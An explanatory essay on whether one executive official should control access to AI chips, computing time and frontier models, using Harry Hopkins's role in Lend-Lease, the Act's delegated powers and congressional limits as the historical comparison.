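# Harry Hopkins, Lend-Lease and how much control one official should have over AI compute

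## The question, and what a reader needs to know first

Lend-Lease was the US programme that supplied allies with arms, food and materials from 1941 to 1945 without requiring them to pay in cash. President Franklin Roosevelt relied on his adviser Harry Hopkins to direct it in its first months, and Hopkins kept a strong influence over wartime supply after that. The question here is whether one official in the executive branch should control who gets advanced AI chips, computing time and access to the most capable AI models, as Hopkins controlled who got American weapons.

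Congress gave the Lend-Lease powers to the President, not to Hopkins, whom the statute never mentions. The text, reproduced in the National Archives' *Lend-Lease Act (1941)*, let the President send supplies to any country "whose defense the President deems vital" to that of the United States, and act through any department, agency or officer he chose. Roosevelt let Hopkins make or prepare decisions that legally belonged to the President, and he could take them back whenever he liked. Anyone who wants to copy the precedent for AI therefore has to say who would hold the legal authority and be able to take back decisions, as well as which official would exercise it day to day.

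### Why Britain could not pay, and what Lend-Lease did

In 1939 Congress relaxed its ban on selling arms to countries at war, but buyers such as Britain still had to pay in gold or dollars, and a 1934 law cut Britain off from American loans. Britain earned dollars by exporting. The historian Warren Kimball explains in *Lend-Lease Act (1941)* that the shift from making exports to making weapons reduced that income just as Britain's arms bills were growing.

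In *The British Prime Minister (Churchill) to President Roosevelt*, dated 7 December 1940, Churchill set out the prospects for the coming year and tied American safety to the survival of British sea power. In a passage quoted in Financial History (2015), he warned that Britain's current orders exceeded its remaining foreign exchange many times over. "The moment approaches when we shall no longer be able to pay cash," he wrote. Ten days later Roosevelt gave reporters his answer, a comparison with a man who lends his neighbour a garden hose to put out a fire and expects repayment in kind rather than in money.

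Britain's main problem was paying for future orders. By the start of 1941, British commitments had reached the limit of the dollars the country could expect to have, as Roosevelt told Congress in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *First Report Under the Act of March 11, 1941 (Lend-Lease Act)* (1941). Deliveries on contracts signed in 1940 continued through 1941, but without a new arrangement, weapons would have stopped arriving as those contracts ran out.

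Lend-Lease solved this by making the US government the customer. American departments bought the goods with money from Congress, under ordinary American defence contracts, and the goods could pass to a foreign government only with the President's consent. Allocation means deciding who receives a scarce resource, how much, in what order and on what conditions. Under Lend-Lease it happened twice, first when the President set money aside for an order and again when he released the finished goods, which could be months or years later. Congress voted $7 billion on 27 March 1941. By the end of May Roosevelt had allocated about $4.3 billion, but only about $75 million worth of goods had changed hands under the Act. Bombers and cargo ships take a long time to build, so whoever influenced the allocations of 1941 also influenced what the allies would receive well after that year.

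The programme provided about $50 billion in supplies to thirty-eight countries during the war, according to Max Paul Friedman's encyclopedia entry, printed alongside Kimball's. About $30 billion of that went to Britain, and most of the rest to the Soviet Union, China and France. The recipients repaid roughly $10 billion, and the Roosevelt and Truman administrations treated the allies' fighting as sufficient payment for most of the remainder.

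### Who Hopkins was

Hopkins came from Iowa and started out as a social worker in New York. He ran emergency relief for the state while Roosevelt was its governor, and from 1933 he ran relief for the federal government. His largest agency, the Works Progress Administration, employed 8.5 million people over its life. He had shown that he could spend public money quickly and on a huge scale. He had also feuded with colleagues, most notably Harold Ickes, who headed a rival public works programme. Hopkins was Secretary of Commerce from December 1938 to September 1940, while his health worsened after stomach cancer.

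On 10 May 1940, the day Germany invaded the Low Countries, Roosevelt asked a tired Hopkins to stay for dinner and then for the night. Hopkins lived in the White House for the next three and a half years.

In January 1941, while Congress was still considering the Lend-Lease bill, Roosevelt sent Hopkins to Britain and told the press that he had no official title or special powers. But according to the history site StMU Research Scholars, which cites Hopkins's biographer David Roll, Hopkins had two specific assignments. He was to judge whether the British could hold out with American help, and to give Churchill the sense that help would come, without committing the United States to anything in particular. After the Act passed, Roosevelt formally put him in charge of getting supplies to the front. TIME called the step "purely formal", since signs of it had been visible for weeks.

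In the spring of 1941, Hopkins directed Lend-Lease without a department or a statutory office, but he had the President's confidence and lived down the hall from him. This arrangement lasted only until October 1941, when a new Office of Lend-Lease Administration took over the programme under Edward Stettinius. In September 1943 the work moved again, to the Foreign Economic Administration under Leo Crowley. Hopkins continued to influence supply from other positions, but because his role changed, any claim about his control needs to specify a date.

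### What compute is, and why it is scarce

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Training means adjusting a model using very large amounts of data until it can perform useful tasks, and running it means producing an answer to each request. Both happen mostly on specialised chips, many of them descended from graphics processors, and operators install these chips by the thousand in data centres.

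*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments can control compute much more easily than the other two technical inputs to AI, data and algorithms. Big data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. A seller can withhold chips, whereas anyone who obtains a trained model can easily copy it. Officials can count chips and measure what they do, and a few companies dominate several key steps in making them. The paper discusses allocating compute as one way a government could use this control, without recommending a particular scheme, and lists the concentration of power among the dangers.

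Control over the allocation of AI compute matters only while compute is scarce, as it is now. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, reported $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue for the quarter that ended in October 2026, 110% more than a year earlier, and says it could sell more. Martin (2026), in *What Nvidia’s Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania*, reports that the company's finance chief, Colette Kress, told analysts in August that customers' forecasts pointed to sales doubling next year, but that limits on supply would hold growth to about 70%. Martin puts the unmet demand at more than $100 billion. In November Nvidia raised its growth forecast to 75%, according to Wheatley (2026), in *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*.

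A company has obvious reasons to advertise strong demand for its products, but its resellers describe much the same shortage. One told Martin that business customers might wait eight to twelve months for any equipment, but another knew of a supplier that had certain systems in stock and could ship them in about two weeks. The tightest constraint is on memory chips, which Nvidia buys from other firms.

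Chips also need a data centre with power. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) models the finances of a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries and finds that how quickly the site gets powered and running matters more than electricity prices or taxes. It estimates that going from project approval to working chips takes about 24 months in the United States and 42 in Germany. A year's delay would cost the American site some $550 million out of a lifetime value of roughly $10 billion. *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion* (Bryant, 2026) points to shortages of equipment and labour and to slow permits. An official who controlled only chips would therefore have less control over compute than the job title suggests, because buyers cannot use chips without a grid connection.

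Phillips-Robins and colleagues also estimate that the United States hosted around 75% of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025, and that a single company, Google, held about a quarter of the global total. American companies therefore make most decisions about who gets compute, using machines in the United States, and they do so largely through prices and contracts. In 1941, by contrast, the government had already bought the weapons it supplied under Lend-Lease, so some official had to divide them up. Most compute doesn't need such an official, and a government that appointed one would be adding him to a market that already works without one.

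### Three things an official might allocate

"Control over compute" can mean control over chip exports, computing time or access to models. Each requires different powers and has different effects.

Chips for export are the closest equivalent to a Lend-Lease shipment. They are physical goods that cross a border, and the government controls them through export licences, which give permission to send a controlled item to a foreign buyer. The decision to grant a licence is hard to reverse because a chip in a foreign data centre keeps working even if Washington later regrets the sale.

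Computing time is a share of the hours on a machine that stays where it is. The US government owns some large computers, chiefly at its national laboratories, and can give time on them to whomever it chooses. It might also try to commandeer time on private machines in an emergency, though how far the law allows that is a separate question. Time is more flexible than hardware because an official can let a laboratory use ten thousand chips for a month and then let someone else use them. The closest wartime equivalent is space on a factory's production schedule.

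Model access is permission to use a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models at a given time. The developer runs the model on its own machines and users send requests over a network, so whoever controls the permission can grant access or cut it off without moving any chips. Owning compute does not by itself give access to these models. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, the policy researcher Anton Leicht proposed that countries build data centres for the leading AI companies and ask for guaranteed access to frontier models in return. Countries would not need to negotiate for access if having the chips already provided it.

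Until recently, AI developers decided who could use their newest models first. CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (July 2026), citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration had begun to choose which companies get access first. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not give approvals for releases. At least for model access, then, the Hopkins question is no longer only about proposals.

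An official could hold any one of these powers without the others. An official with all of them would decide which foreign countries can build their own AI systems, who gets to use public machines, and who may use the best systems made by private companies. Even on the most generous reading of his influence, Hopkins did not have power this broad in 1941.

### Three questions inside one

Whether Hopkins is a model for any of this depends on the answers to three narrower questions.

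**Did Hopkins really control allocations?** The law is a poor guide to whether an official makes decisions or carries messages for the person who does. Economists distinguish formal authority, the legal right to make a decision, from real authority, effective control over it. The text of the Lend-Lease Act can settle who held formal authority, but only letters, orders and minutes can show who held real authority, and a single document can mislead. The chapter on organisation in the U.S. Government Publishing Office report of June 1941 describes an orderly sequence in which foreign governments filed requests, departments studied them, a small coordinating office and the Budget Director approved the recommendations, and the President made the allocation. The chapter never mentions Hopkins, so someone who read nothing else would think he had no part in the programme, whereas TIME alone would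 suggest that he ran it.

**Did his control serve the President's aims, and what were its drawbacks?** Shipment figures record who received what and when, so a reader can compare them with what Roosevelt said he wanted. They do not prove that Hopkins was the cause, because factory output, shipping space and German submarines also determined what arrived. The drawbacks are clearer in the disputed cases, above all aid to the Soviet Union, over which critics attacked Hopkins's judgement and some attacked his loyalty. Another drawback was that much of the work depended on one seriously ill man. Service to the President's aims is also a limited test, because a faithful agent will carry out a mistaken policy as efficiently as a wise one.

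**Would the same arrangement be safe when the resource is compute?** This question would remain open even if Hopkins passed both of the earlier tests. "Safe" here means protected against honest error and favouritism by the official, and also against misuse by the President who appoints him, a danger that Roosevelt's trust in Hopkins did nothing to reduce. Theories of delegation describe when a person in power gains by handing decisions to a trusted subordinate, and whether AI chips and models meet those conditions is a factual question. Present law shows how much one official could already do without a new Act of Congress. The record of 2025 and 2026 comes closest to a direct test, because officials then made decisions about chips and model access, but it is short and some of it comes from anonymous sources.

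## What the Lend-Lease Act gave the President, and what Congress held back

Congress and Roosevelt put formal authority over Lend-Lease in writing, so it is much easier to trace than real authority. The U.S. Congress's *An Act to Promote the Defense of the United States* (1941), popularly called the Lend-Lease Act, was less than three printed pages long. It left Roosevelt almost free to choose who received American goods and on what terms, but Congress kept control of the money and set an end date for his powers. Roosevelt then delegated more and more of his authority, and by the end of October 1941 Edward Stettinius, a former chairman of U.S. Steel, rather than Hopkins, could exercise nearly all of it.

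### What the President could do

Section 3(a) contains the main powers. Whenever the President thought it in the interest of national defence, he could authorise any department head, including the Secretaries of War and the Navy, to make or buy goods for a foreign government and to "sell, transfer title to, exchange, lease, lend, or otherwise dispose of" them. Departments could also repair a recipient's equipment, hand over the plans and designs that went with transferred goods, and release the goods for export.

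The Act let the President aid any country whose defence he deemed vital to American defence. Congress did not list eligible countries or define "vital", so the legal test was the President's own judgement. Thirty-three countries became eligible in the first year, according to Marcus Erlandson's chapter on Lend-Lease in Gropman's *The Big 'L'* (1997), a study of American wartime logistics. Roosevelt added the Soviet Union on 7 November 1941 by declaring its defence vital.

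The range of goods was almost as open. A "defense article" could be a weapon, a machine tool, a spare part, or any farm or industrial product "for defense". *To Promote the Defense of the United States* (1941), the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' report recommending the bill, gave cotton and wheat as examples. The committee set stricter limits on information. An official could explain to the British how to use a bombsight they had received, but could not tell them about the defences of the Panama Canal.

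The Act gave the President these powers "notwithstanding the provisions of any other law". The committee explained that the phrase suspended conflicting laws for Lend-Lease purposes and left them in force for everything else. For example, Lend-Lease would override a 1917 statute that banned sending abroad a warship built for a nation at war. The War Department could also ship weapons to Greece without an export licence. Labour laws still applied to the factories, because nothing in the bill conflicted with them.

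Section 3(b) let the President provide aid on whatever terms he "deems satisfactory", and the return to the United States could be money, goods, property or "any other direct or indirect benefit". Erlandson recounts that Roosevelt told his Treasury Secretary, Henry Morgenthau, that he meant to control all allocations and set the terms of repayment himself, and that Morgenthau told the drafters to leave repayment "very much up in the air". The final wording allowed the President to make what was in effect a gift, and the House committee openly accepted this. It wrote that Britain's use of the weapons to defend itself could be benefit enough, since a British victory would reduce American defence costs and a longer British resistance would give the United States time to rearm.

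Section 9 matters most for the comparison with Hopkins. It let the President exercise any power under the Act "through such department, agency, or officer as he shall direct". The committee called this provision customary and gave the example of the Secretary of War deciding whether a tank's armour should be one inch thick or two. But "any power" also covered much larger decisions, such as which country got the tank. Section 9 set no conditions on the person chosen. The President did not have to pick someone the Senate had confirmed, publish the appointment, or tell Congress which powers he had delegated.

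Section 3(a) still imposed one practical restraint, because the President had to authorise a department head to make any transfer. Even an adviser with all of the President's powers under section 9 would have needed the Army, the Navy or another department to buy the goods and hand them over.

### What Congress held back

The administration's allies introduced the bill on 10 January 1941. It already contained two of the eventual limits: new purchases would need new appropriations, and recipients could not pass goods on without the President's consent. The House committee held hearings for nearly two weeks and added four more limits on 30 January. Comparing the committee's text with the signed Act shows that Congress added others before the final vote.

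| Limit | When Congress added it | What it left open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consultation with the Army Chief of Staff or the Chief of Naval Operations before the President disposed of goods not made or bought for Lend-Lease | House committee, January | The President could reject their advice |
| Expiry of the powers on 30 June 1943 | House committee, January | Departments could finish existing contracts, though the final Act stopped this on 1 July 1946 |
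| A report to Congress at least every 90 days | House committee, January | The President could leave out anything he thought it against the public interest to disclose |
| No authority for naval convoys under the Act | House committee, January | Any power to order convoys under other law |
| A $1.3 billion cap on goods bought with earlier appropriations | Before final passage | Executive officials put a value on the goods |
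| No disposal of goods bought with future non-Lend-Lease money unless Congress allowed it | Before final passage | Goods bought with Lend-Lease money |
| Early termination by concurrent resolution | Before final passage | Both houses had to agree |

The committee's amendments mattered a good deal, especially the expiry date, which obliged the administration to come back and ask for more time. Erlandson counts only two other amendments as significant, the $1.3 billion cap and the rule on future appropriations. The Act is dated 11 March, as the National Archives transcript confirms. Erlandson says Roosevelt signed it on 8 March, but that was the day of the Senate vote.

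Control of money was Congress's strongest limit on the President. Section 6 permitted later appropriations but supplied no funds, and the House committee pointed out that officials could not legally sign contracts until Congress had voted the money or authorised the commitment. When Congress voted $7 billion on 27 March, it divided the sum by purpose. The appropriation act, which the U.S. Government Publishing Office reprinted with the first report to Congress, provided $2.054 billion for aircraft, $1.343 billion for guns and ammunition, $1.35 billion for farm and industrial goods, $629 million for ships and smaller sums for the rest. The President could move up to 20% out of any main category, which meant at most $270 million from farm and industrial goods, but he could not increase any main category by more than 30%.

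Congress had this hold over allocation because the government was buying the goods. Most AI compute belongs to private companies. A legislature that wanted to restrain an official who allocated their chips would have to write the limits into the law that created the official's powers, because withholding purchase money would not be enough.

The same $7 billion appropriation act also let the President keep goods bought with Lend-Lease money for American forces if he judged that this would better serve American defence. An ally therefore had no legal claim to the finished weapons, even if he had approved its order. The act thus made the President responsible for dividing weapons between the United States and its allies as they came off the production line, as well as among the allies.

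The $1.3 billion cap allowed more than the figure suggests. It applied to goods the government already had or had already paid for, and how much it allowed depended on how officials valued them. In his letter with the first report, Roosevelt mentioned surplus weapons released to Britain in June 1940 and valued at more than $43 million. Excluding the aircraft, they had cost about $300 million to make during the First World War. At a similar discount, $1.3 billion would have covered old equipment that had originally cost some $9 billion. Those stocks were unusually old, so newer equipment would have used up the allowance faster. The cap was nowhere near restricting anyone at first, because by 31 May 1941 departments had transferred only about $64 million of goods that counted against it.

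Congress could have ended the programme early by concurrent resolution, which needs only a simple majority in each house and does not go to the President, so he cannot veto it. Repealing the law over Roosevelt's objection would have taken two-thirds of each house. This leaves aside whether such a clause would be lawful now. Congress never passed such a resolution. The expiry date gave it regular occasions to reconsider the powers, and it renewed them each time, including in 1943. In the three months to June 1944, the United States supplied $4.045 billion of goods and services, more than half the first appropriation, according to the White House's *Sixteenth Report to Congress on Lend-Lease Operations*. The new President, Harry Truman, was still asking for money in June 1945, when he told Congress that lend-lease was "a positive weapon of waging war" and that he needed it to defeat Japan quickly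 (Truman 1945).

The executive branch also kept up the reports. The White House's *Twentieth Report to Congress on Lend-Lease Operations* covered the period to 30 June 1945, an average of about one report every eleven weeks since the Act passed. The reports gave Congress totals by department and type of goods, but they were much less useful for checking individual decisions, because they arrived afterwards, the President could withhold details, and the Act did not require him to name the official who had made each decision.

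The ban on passing goods to third parties restrained the recipients and added to the President's control. Before any transfer, the recipient's ambassador or another accredited officer had to promise that his government would not give the goods to anyone else without the President's consent. Departments also had to report the quantity, value and destination of every export to the agency that administered export controls, which created a central record.

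Private production lay largely outside the Lend-Lease Act, but Congress covered it in the Vinson Priorities Act of 31 May 1941, which allowed officials to put Lend-Lease orders ahead of private ones. If defence needs caused a shortage of a material, the President could allocate it as he thought necessary among military and private buyers, including exporters. He could also demand information from companies and inspect their premises, and he could again act through any officer he chose. A government that wanted to decide who could use privately owned compute would need powers closer to these than to those in the Lend-Lease Act.

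### The case against giving one man this much power

Eight members of the House Committee on Foreign Affairs, led by Hamilton Fish, opposed the bill in a dissent that the committee printed on 31 January. They said they favoured helping Britain but that it needed dollars, and offered a $2 billion credit instead. They argued that the bill gave the President "unlimited, unprecedented, and unpredictable powers" and allowed him to seize anything in the country and give it away. They applied an old remark by Roosevelt's own Secretary of State, Cordell Hull, to the bill, saying that this was "too much power for a bad man to have" and that a good man would not want it. William Castle, a former Under Secretary of State, told the committee that the bill's real purpose was "to create a dictatorship".

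The charge about seizure was exaggerated. The committee's majority said the bill did not enlarge the government's power to requisition property, and the final text covers making and procuring goods, not confiscating them. But the dissenters were right that several amendments were weak. One required consultation but not consent. The dissenters wanted the highest Army and Navy officers to certify in writing that the country could spare the arms before any sale to Britain. They also wanted a one-year limit on the powers and a vote of Congress before the President disposed of any naval vessel.

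The most far-sighted demand from the bill's critics was that Congress name the countries that could receive aid. They warned that if Congress left the choice open, Roosevelt could send planes to Russia. Nine months later he had made the Soviet Union eligible, a decision many people now think was wise. A list written in January 1941 would probably have left the Soviet Union out, and Roosevelt would have had to ask Congress to add it during the German invasion.

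The dissenters complained about passing every problem "on to one man", meaning Roosevelt. They did not object to section 9 or ask who might use these powers in his name. The amendments likewise restrained what the executive branch could do and for how long, but put almost no limits on which person inside it could act. Anyone drafting a similar law for AI chips would have to add such limits, because the 1941 Act offers no model for them.

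The bill still passed comfortably. *Laying Administrative Foundations*, a chapter in the Budget Bureau's 1946 history of wartime government, records votes of 260 to 165 in the House on 8 February and 60 to 31 in the Senate on 8 March. The House accepted the Senate's changes by 317 to 71 on 11 March, and Roosevelt signed it the same day.

### Who received the powers, in order

Before the Act passed, officials proposed several committees to run the programme, most of them made up of the Secretaries of War, the Navy and the Treasury and one other senior member. Roosevelt turned them all down. According to *Laying Administrative Foundations*, this spared him from overruling a cabinet committee whose members wanted to arm American forces first. That is a sympathetic explanation from an agency of his own office, but it fits what he had told Morgenthau about deciding allocations himself.

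On 27 March 1941, the day of the first appropriation, Roosevelt designated Hopkins "to advise and assist" him in carrying out Lend-Lease. Under that wording, the President kept every legal decision. Hopkins could recommend that Britain get a shipment of guns, but a department still needed Roosevelt's authority to hand them over.

Five weeks later, Executive Order 8751 of 2 May created the first formal organisation, the Division of Defense Aid Reports, headed by an executive officer. Its duties were to process requests, keep accounts, prepare reports and do whatever else the President assigned. On 6 May Roosevelt appointed Major General James Burns to run it, under the President's own direction and supervision. Erlandson dates the Division itself to 6 May, but the U.S. Government Publishing Office's copy of the order is dated 2 May.

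The Division could not yet make final decisions. Under the procedure that the War Department adopted in April, a request went to the White House for a presidential directive even after the Chief of Staff had recommended it and the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, had approved it. The War Department obtained these directives through Burns's Division. Stimson had ordered his staff to treat all Lend-Lease papers as "immediate action", but the programme had more than 2,000 requests in its first eleven weeks, too many to keep sending every one to the President.

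Roosevelt therefore began to delegate in steps, as *Laying Administrative Foundations* describes. On 20 June he let Burns, as executive officer, determine the value of goods and services. This task was technical but had some importance because of the $1.3 billion cap. In a letter of 26 July, he let Burns transfer goods worth up to $15 million to any country that the President had already declared eligible. Burns was then the first official below the President who could legally release Lend-Lease goods on his own decision.

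A letter of 29 August gave Burns much broader authority. Within the funds that Roosevelt had allocated, Burns could now make or cancel transfers of most goods and change the quantities that departments bought. This authority covered the more routine part of the programme. Roosevelt kept control of aircraft, aircraft engines, anti-aircraft guns, tanks and ships, which the services and the allies competed for hardest. Those categories had taken nearly two-thirds of the money allocated by the end of May.

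Stettinius arrived that autumn. A handbook by the Office for Emergency Management, the part of the President's office that housed the new defence agencies, already lists him as Lend-Lease Administrator while the Division still existed, with Burns below him as executive officer. Hopkins is not on the Division's staff list. On 28 October Roosevelt replaced the Division with the Office of Lend-Lease Administration. According to the chapter in Gropman, Stettinius could now exercise any authority that the Act gave to the President, subject to any policies the President might set. He could therefore sign decisions that had previously needed Roosevelt's signature.

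This was the broadest formal delegation of the Act's powers, but it was not quite complete in practice. Roosevelt himself made the declaration on the Soviet Union ten days later. Other officials handled the general terms of British aid, chiefly Hull at the State Department, who pressed Britain to promise freer trade after the war. The two governments signed their agreement on 23 February 1942.

Stettinius's authority over weapons then shrank because Congress changed how it funded them. In April 1942, Erlandson writes, Congress began to appropriate all funds for war materials, including the allies' share, directly to the Army and Navy. Until then, Stettinius's office had received that share and paid the services to buy for it. Now the services bought weapons without marking them as American or allied, and decided who would get them once they were finished. By then a British-American board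 for assigning munitions was also at work, and Hopkins chaired its Washington branch. Stettinius kept his powers under the Act, but other people controlled most of the weapons to which those powers might have applied.

Roosevelt made the last wartime change to Lend-Lease's administration on 25 September 1943, when he ordered its move to Crowley's Foreign Economic Administration in Executive Order 9380. *Emergency War Agencies*, an official directory, shows that the new agency also took in economic warfare, foreign relief, and the purchase of food and raw materials abroad. Crowley had a wider portfolio than Stettinius, but Lend-Lease was only one of several foreign economic programmes he ran.

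These documents show who had the legal authority to approve a transfer at each date. In June 1941, a transfer of $10 million in trucks needed the President's authority; in August Burns could approve it, and in November Stettinius could. None of the orders authorized Hopkins to approve one alone. The documents can't show who chose the recipient, because if Burns released a shipment in August, the paperwork would look the same whether he had weighed the request himself or Hopkins had telephoned that morning and told him what to do.

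## How Hopkins controlled allocations in practice

Hopkins had the most influence over allocations in 1941, when everyone who wanted American weapons needed Roosevelt's consent and going through Hopkins was often the quickest way to get it. From early 1942 he held a formal post as chairman of the Washington branch of the Munitions Assignments Board, but committees of officers below him settled most assignments. It is much harder to say how often he changed Roosevelt's mind, because the two men lived in the same house and had little need to write to each other.

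### March to October 1941: the last adviser before the signature

In the spring of 1941, a British request for weapons passed through the War Department and General Burns's Division before it reached the White House. Hopkins, as Roosevelt's adviser on Lend-Lease, came near the end of this process, just before the President's signature. There were 2,000 requests in the first eleven weeks, or about 26 a day. Roosevelt can't have studied many of them closely, so his advisers had a good deal of room to shape the result.

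Sources disagree about how much of that freedom Hopkins used. Marcus Erlandson, in Gropman, writes that Roosevelt made all the major distribution decisions himself and counted on Hopkins "to keep an eye on things". Averell Harriman did the same job in London, where people called him the "Expediter". The FDR Library, in its guide to Hopkins's papers, says instead that Roosevelt put Hopkins in charge of Lend-Lease. That misstates his legal powers, but many of the people who dealt with him would have agreed with it.

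Hopkins's influence came from his access to Roosevelt. Time's *The Thin Man*, a review of the 1948 biography by Roosevelt's former speechwriter Robert Sherwood, describes him working in his bedroom at a card table and wandering the White House corridors in a sloppy dressing gown to consult the President. By the start of 1941, according to the International Churchill Society, Roosevelt was used to trying out ideas on Hopkins and trusted his opinion.

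This access gave Hopkins real authority because he could get a quick answer for a request he favoured, while a department waited its turn. Officials who disliked his view could not easily tell whether the President shared it, and if they appealed to Roosevelt, he might discuss the matter with Hopkins that same evening. Hopkins could also act without asking, because in Time's account he usually knew Roosevelt's mind well enough not to need specific instructions. Roosevelt once asked Stalin to treat Hopkins "with the identical confidence" he would feel in talking to the President directly. An adviser with similar access today could steer decisions about AI chips in the same way, and each export licence file would carry only the signature of the official with formal authority.

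But knowing what Roosevelt wanted did not in itself give Hopkins power over him. If Hopkins always did what Roosevelt would have done, he saved the President a great deal of work but changed few allocations. We could see independent power only where the two men wanted different things, and neither had much reason to record such disagreements.

A British request from August 1941 shows both how useful Hopkins was and how many other people were involved. The British wanted a joint conference on the "Victory Programme", an estimate of all the weapons needed to defeat Germany. According to *North American Supply* (Hall, 1955), a volume of the British official history, Jean Monnet of the British supply mission in Washington telephoned on 23 August to say that Roosevelt had accepted the idea. Hopkins then confirmed it, as did the American ambassador and the American military mission in London. When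 the conference met in September, its planning committee of staff officers discussed an American plan to divide aircraft by percentages. The British were shocked to learn that by June 1942 they would receive 1,800 fewer aircraft than expected under this plan, a third of them heavy and medium bombers.

On 25 September Churchill wrote to Hopkins about the shortage. He said the promises to Russia made "grievous inroads" into what Britain and the United States needed, and suggested that the United States might bring its production plans forward by six months. None of Roosevelt's orders had given Hopkins authority over production, but Churchill presumably wrote to him because a message to Hopkins was close to a message to Roosevelt. But Roosevelt himself gave the British new assurances about tanks after the conference, and Churchill said these more than restored what he had expected before it.

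Erlandson names three departments that resented the arrangement. Hull's State Department had lost control of an important instrument of foreign policy, Morgenthau had hoped that the Treasury would keep its central role in allied purchasing, and the War Department feared that a military aid programme outside its control would disrupt its own planning. They objected mainly that Roosevelt had kept the decisions in the White House, and Hopkins was the most visible sign of this.

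The Army and Navy also had a practical case. According to the George C. Marshall Foundation's *Arcadia* (2014), a chapter from Forrest Pogue's biography of General George Marshall, Marshall, then Army Chief of Staff, and his Navy counterpart, Admiral Harold Stark, tried in August 1941 to bring the allocation of weapons under the service chiefs, but failed. The British had also worried for months that the Americans had no orderly method of dividing munitions between their own forces and their allies. An informal system suited whoever had Hopkins's attention, but officers on both sides of the Atlantic had to plan without knowing what weapons they would get.

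### October 1941 to January 1942: a go-between at the White House

After 28 October Stettinius could sign most Lend-Lease decisions, so Hopkins mattered less to routine transfers. Stettinius's organisation stayed small, and in January 1943 he told Congress that it had fewer than 600 people worldwide. The departments kept physical control of the goods. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the War and Navy Departments froze Lend-Lease shipments for a few days and diverted some aircraft and other supplies to American units.

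Hopkins remained the person to approach about matters that only Roosevelt could settle. Hall and Wrigley (1956), in *Studies of Overseas Supply*, a companion volume of the British official history, describe a personal message of 15 December from Hopkins to Lord Beaverbrook, who ran British war production. Hopkins proposed a conference on how to produce and allocate the world's raw materials. Two days later Roosevelt wrote to William Batt, an American production official, telling him to organise one. Given these dates, Hopkins may have thought of the plan himself or passed on a decision that Roosevelt had already made. In January Roosevelt and Churchill replaced the conference with a board of two men.

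The best example of Hopkins's work in this period comes from Christmas 1941, when Churchill was staying at the White House for Arcadia, the first wartime conference between Britain and the United States. On the evening of 24 December, without his military advisers, Roosevelt agreed to discuss giving the British reinforcements meant for the Philippines if they could not reach General Douglas MacArthur there. Marshall and his colleagues heard about it the next morning and hurried to Stimson's office. Stimson telephoned Hopkins and warned that if Roosevelt kept making decisions this way, he would need a new Secretary of War.

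According to the George C. Marshall Foundation chapter, Hopkins already disliked Roosevelt's habit of casually accepting Churchill's proposals. He waited until Roosevelt and Churchill were talking together, then told them what Stimson had said. Both denied making any such agreement. When Roosevelt later complained about inaccurate rumours, Stimson read to him from a British secretary's record of the conversation, and Roosevelt assured his advisers that he did not intend to deprive MacArthur of men or supplies.

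In this dispute over scarce forces, Roosevelt made the final decision, and Stimson supplied the threat and the evidence. Hopkins made sure the two leaders heard the objection while they could still drop the idea without much embarrassment. He did something similar three days later, when Churchill was resisting Marshall's plan for a single commander in the south-west Pacific. Hopkins begged Churchill not to refuse before he knew which officer the Americans had in mind (the British general Archibald Wavell) and arranged for Marshall to argue the case in Churchill's bedroom. Churchill gave way the same day.

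Hopkins also had a formal role in allocation by then. After Pearl Harbor, Roosevelt had appointed him, Marshall and Stark to a strategic munitions board to plan how to divide weapons between American forces and the countries receiving aid, but the board had not held a formal meeting before the British arrived.

### The White House meeting of 14 January 1942

The Arcadia conference set up the Combined Chiefs of Staff, the committee of top American and British commanders, to direct the two countries' strategy. That left open who would allocate finished weapons. In early January a British representative suggested that a committee in Washington assign weapons to Britain in bulk, and that a British committee then distribute them among the countries Britain supplied. American officers suspected that the British wanted to use American supplies for purely British ends. On 13 January Marshall accepted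 separate allocation committees in Washington and London, but insisted that "there could be only one Combined Chiefs of Staff" above them.

Earlier in the conference, Hopkins had suggested a board of two civilians, one American and one British, to advise on allocation. Beaverbrook wanted a supreme command over supply, with Hopkins coordinating production in the United States, Britain and Canada. By mid-January these ideas had merged into a plan for a two-part board that would report to Roosevelt and Churchill, independently of the Combined Chiefs. The plan would have given Hopkins a stronger formal position than he had at any time in 1941.

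Roosevelt called Marshall in for a short private talk before the final conference. The Office of the Historian's *Wednesday, January 14, 1942*, the State Department's schedule of the day, puts the talk at about 5 p.m., half an hour before the conference. With Hopkins present, Roosevelt handed Marshall a draft order setting up boards under Hopkins and Beaverbrook. Marshall replied that he could not continue to accept the responsibilities of his office unless the Combined Chiefs controlled supply. He believed a civilian body could wreck an agreed plan by refusing to release the weapons for it. Erlandson, in Gropman, treats Marshall's reply as a flat threat to resign. Pogue, in the George C. Marshall Foundation chapter, thinks it was probably more rhetorical than serious, but that its earnestness impressed Roosevelt.

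Roosevelt turned to Hopkins, apparently expecting him to defend the draft. Hopkins agreed completely with Marshall, who was surprised and pleased. The exchange is good evidence of Hopkins's standing, because Roosevelt's first response to a challenge from his most important general was to ask Hopkins. But it doesn't show whether Hopkins or Marshall persuaded Roosevelt. He might have given way to Marshall alone, because a threat by the Army's chief to resign five weeks after Pearl Harbor would have been hard to ignore.

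Eighteen people attended the full conference at 5:30 p.m., according to the Office of the Historian's *Meeting of Roosevelt and Churchill with their military advisers, 5:30 p.m*. Its *United States Minutes* are typed on War Department stationery, so the surviving American record probably comes from one of Marshall's own officers. Roosevelt said he opposed creating more boards, but that circumstances made some of them desirable. After describing boards for raw materials and shipping, he proposed putting all munitions into a common pool. A committee under the Combined Chiefs, with a civilian chairman and groups in Washington and London, would advise on assignments. He credited this idea to Marshall and General Henry Arnold, the head of the Army Air Forces.

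Beaverbrook asked who would advise him on how weapons were to be divided, and whom he should approach if he wanted goods for Russia. Roosevelt referred him to the Combined Chiefs and added that anyone who disagreed could appeal to the President and the Prime Minister. Admiral Dudley Pound, the head of the Royal Navy, asked who would represent Britain in Washington. Churchill answered that it would be the members of the Combined Chiefs, with Hopkins as chairman.

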